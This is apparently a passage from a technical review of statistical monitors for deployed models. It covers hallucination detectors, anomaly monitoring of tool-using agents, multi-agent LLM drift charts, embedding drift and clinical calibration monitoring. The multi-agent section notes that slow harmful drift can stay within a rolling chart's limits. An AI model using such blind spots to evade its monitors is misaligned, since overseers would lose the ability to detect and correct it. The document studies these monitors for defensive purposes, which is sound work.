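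The detector receives 33 features for every token. They include statistics of the text, the generating model's log probabilities, and the output of a second model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. A recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order and retains information about earlier ones, estimates the probability p_t that token t is hallucinated. The learned CUSUM then adds up the log odds:

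S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log( p_t/(1 − p_t) ) − k).

The constant k is halfway between the average log odds for faithful tokens and the average for hallucinated tokens. The network's output replaces the log-likelihood ratio, which nobody can write down for 33 related features.

Itkin estimates that a hallucinated token supplies 3.5 units of evidence on average. Lorden's formula then gives a benchmark delay of log(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, at an ARL of 100 tokens. This is optimistic, because the estimate treats the features as independent and normal. Another estimator gives 2.8 units, which raises the benchmark to 1.6 tokens. The formula also describes long ARLs, so the benchmark isn't a strict limit on the delay at an ARL of 100 tokens.

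The table shows each detector's measured delays for the onsets it caught, with the share caught in brackets. The other two methods judge each token separately.

| Detector | ARL 50 | ARL 100 | ARL 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Boosted decision trees | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Logistic regression | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |

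The delays look short partly because they exclude misses. Counting each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the reply gives an average delay of 56 to 66 tokens at an ARL of 100. Most of the learned CUSUM's advantage over logistic regression comes from better scores for single tokens. Using a nonlinear model accounts for about 13 of the 19 tokens it cuts from the delay, and accumulating evidence accounts for 4 to 5.

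Itkin measured an autocorrelation of 0.94 between neighbouring scores on faithful text, strong enough to make any threshold based on independence useless. The ARL figures avoid this problem because Itkin joined the faithful replies end to end, ran each detector on them and counted the alarms, so the count includes the effects of both autocorrelation and extreme scores. The scores had little skew.

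However, an ARL of 100 tokens is shorter than the average test reply, which has about 126 tokens, so the monitor would give roughly one false alarm per faithful reply. To limit false alarms to one in 100 replies, the ARL would have to be about 12,600 tokens, 63 times the longest in the table. Itkin's calculation of delays treats an alarm before the onset as a miss. Raising the threshold reduces these early alarms, which may explain why the learned CUSUM then catches more onsets.

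### Agents

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, monitors about 15 metrics of agents that use tools, such as latency, cost and user feedback:

1. Standardise each metric with the mean and standard deviation of its recent readings, by default the last 80.
2. Combine the results into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact.
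3. Compare each score with its own EWMA, and raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a set number of recent standard deviations.
4. Calculate how unusual the five scores are together, allowing for their normal correlations. Raise an alarm if this measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, exceeds the 99th percentile of a chi-square distribution.

In ten simulated runs in which agents departed from their goal, the method took 5.6 seconds to detect the problem, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. Its false positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5%. Across all types of anomaly, with both methods set to catch 95% of them, the false positive rate was 7.5% for the method and 18.6% for fixed thresholds. Shukla also reports that the method saves 2.3 to 3.9 seconds over fixed thresholds, which doesn't match the 6.7 seconds saved in the ten runs.

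Shukla does not define the unit of the false positive rate. If it is the share of events that trigger a false alarm, 0.9% is high. Shukla's production log from an office assistant has 8,400 events in two weeks, so that rate would produce about five false alarms a day.

The chi-square limit assumes normal scores, and Shukla did not test the effect of heavy tails or autocorrelation. If the five scores were independent and had the cubic-tailed distribution used earlier, single extreme scores alone would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to over 3%. As with other moving baselines, an extreme reading inflates the rolling standard deviation and can hide a later shift until that reading leaves the window.

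The EWMA test misses slow drift almost completely because its baseline follows the drift. Even a sudden shift must trigger the test quickly, because at the default setting the moving average closes a quarter of the remaining gap with each reading. After five readings, less than a quarter of the original gap is left.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied the same conflict in agents that learn from one another. Five GPT-4o-mini agents repeatedly asked each other questions from a list of 50, and the correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. The researchers converted the replies to numerical vectors, measured how much the group's behaviour differed between any two times, and reduced these differences to one number per time step, which they monitored with a Shewhart chart.

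A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned new answers. A chart based on the previous 200 values mostly avoided this. But Helm and colleagues prove that such a chart has only 200 readings to detect a sudden lasting shift. After that, alarms are no more frequent than before the shift. A harmful change that is slow enough can stay within the limits throughout.

The proofs assume independent readings with light tails, but the researchers acknowledge that even the readings in their own simulations aren't independent. A limit of three standard deviations therefore doesn't guarantee the usual rate of one false alarm in about 370 readings. Their calculation also used every time step, including later ones, so a live monitor would first have to fix its coordinates from a reference period.

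### A recommender's internal signals

An operator without outcome labels can monitor embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent its inputs. Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, tested this on 110,000 public Amazon fashion reviews spanning eight years, which the thesis describes as data from a deployed recommendation system. Bruin trained a recommendation model on the early reviews and replayed the later ones in order. The model's AUC stayed near 0.99 until 2020 and fell to about 0.6 by 2022.

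Vector-based metrics, which measure how far new embeddings lie from the average of earlier ones, crossed a warning level of 0.25 an average of 87 days before the AUC began to fall. Distribution-based metrics, which compare the whole spread of values, crossed it 34 days after the decline began.

Using the same warning level for both groups of metrics favours the vector-based ones. In Bruin's synthetic tests, a quarter of the maximum drift raised the vector-based metrics to 0.72 and the distribution-based metrics only to 0.28. Bruin also found that the vector-based metrics gave more false positives, but reports no false alarm rate for either group. Adjusting the warning levels so that both groups have the same false alarm rate could shrink the difference considerably.

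The 87 days are also weak evidence about other systems. Bruin averaged over several periods of falling performance, but the yearly figures show one long decline, so these periods are hardly independent cases. Bruin did not test for autocorrelation or heavy tails. Unlike WATCH, the embedding metrics can't distinguish a harmless change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

### When treatment changes the outcome

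Clinical prediction models usually get outcome labels, but the predictions can alter those outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 50% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. Only 25% then have the complication, so the accurate model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore monitor only patients who receive standard care. These patients are not typical, because doctors treat high-risk patients more often, and increasingly so as they come to trust the model. Overall accuracy among the untreated can change for that reason alone. The method instead checks calibration, meaning whether patients with a given predicted risk have the complication as often as before. This works under either of two conditions:

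- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Unrecorded factors do influence the decision, but the bias they cause stays constant over time.

In the logistic version, each untreated patient contributes

(y_i − p_i)·z_i,

where y_i is 1 if the complication occurs and 0 otherwise, p_i is the risk expected from the baseline, and z_i contains the predictors, such as the model's output. Without drift, the average contribution is zero. The detector adds up the contributions since every possible change time and takes the largest total, ignoring signs. It keeps re-estimating the baseline, but only from earlier patients.

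The threshold changes with every patient. The method simulates outcomes without drift for the patients who arrived, and sets each threshold so that the false alarm probability builds up on a planned schedule. Predictions can therefore be autocorrelated or follow a trend, but the method assumes that each outcome is independent of earlier patients once the prediction is known. An infection spreading through a ward would violate this assumption, and Feng and colleagues did not test such a case. Heavy tails are not a concern with yes-or-no outcomes.

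In their simulations, the target was a 10% false alarm probability. The actual figure was higher with a short baseline and approached 10% as the baseline grew. Other simulations varied the model and the doctors' behaviour:

- **Retraining:** After a large change, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small one, retraining often repaired the model first, and fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm.
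- **Excessive trust:** When doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, changes among high-risk patients took much longer to detect, because few of those patients remained untreated.
- **Changing bias:** When the bias shifted at the same moment as the model deteriorated, and in a direction that hid the deterioration, the power to detect it fell by 30%.

Feng and colleagues also replayed records of 2,434 surgical patients through a model that predicts nausea and vomiting. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a 20% false alarm probability. The alarm came in late 2020, after the statistic had been rising since May. With that false alarm probability, the alarm alone is modest evidence of drift, but the pandemic had changed both the patients and their treatment. A continually retrained version raised no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020. Its baseline included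 the first months of the pandemic, so the result does not show whether retraining would have coped with the shift in May.

The method also assumes that outcomes are known immediately. *Validation is not enough* identifies loss of calibration as an early failure after deployment, and recommends periodic checks that can use delayed or partial outcomes. But if the outcome is death within 30 days, a hospital learns of a death at once and can confirm survival only after 30 days. A monitor that counted outcomes as they arrived would overstate the death rate, so it has to wait until every patient in a group has reached day 30, which adds a month to the detection delay.

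### Clinical monitors since 2025

Monitoring a model's outputs avoids the wait. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated this with two commercial products that read chest X-rays, using existing images from two NHS trusts in Britain. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. For each finding, such as a type of abnormality, a regression on age and sex gives the probability p that the product will report it. To detect a doubling of the odds, a CUSUM adds

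y·log 2 − log(1 + p),

where y is 1 if the product reports the finding and 0 if not. With p = 10%, a report adds 0.60 and its absence subtracts 0.10. A second CUSUM looks for a halving of the odds.

The researchers simulated 5,000 streams without drift for each finding and chose thresholds that gave about a 5% false alarm probability. They saw few alarms, but the 5% applies to each chart separately. A product that reported ten findings independently would have 20 charts and a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The regression adjusts only for age and sex, and the researchers did not test whether the remaining variation was autocorrelated. They also selected the X-rays to represent certain groups of patients, so the stream may not behave like consecutive live cases. The results cover only one of the two trusts, because the platform had already deleted the other's monitoring data under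 a 30-day limit.

Luis and colleagues also asked clinical staff to accept or reject the products' outputs over three months. Acceptance stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. They interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing overreliance. If so, the staff's own reports would become less useful as labels, because the reports would increasingly repeat the product's mistakes.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* retrospectively examines a model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict hospitalisation and death. The model's performance worsened between 2016 and 2021, most sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. One likely cause was that the predicted events became less common. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will have an event and 10% of the others. If the event rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of flagged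 patients who have an event falls from 47% to 30%, though the model's error rates are unchanged. An operator who monitors only that share can't distinguish a lower event rate from a fault in the model.

Averages over all patients can also hide a decline in a model's performance for one group. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences in error rates between patient groups and reports both ARL and detection delay, but describes the work as an initial probe rather than a validated clinical tool. Such monitoring is slow when groups are small. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, a group that makes up 5% of them and has a 10% event rate will have about five events a month. If a model catches 80% of events, its monthly detection rate for that group will have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.
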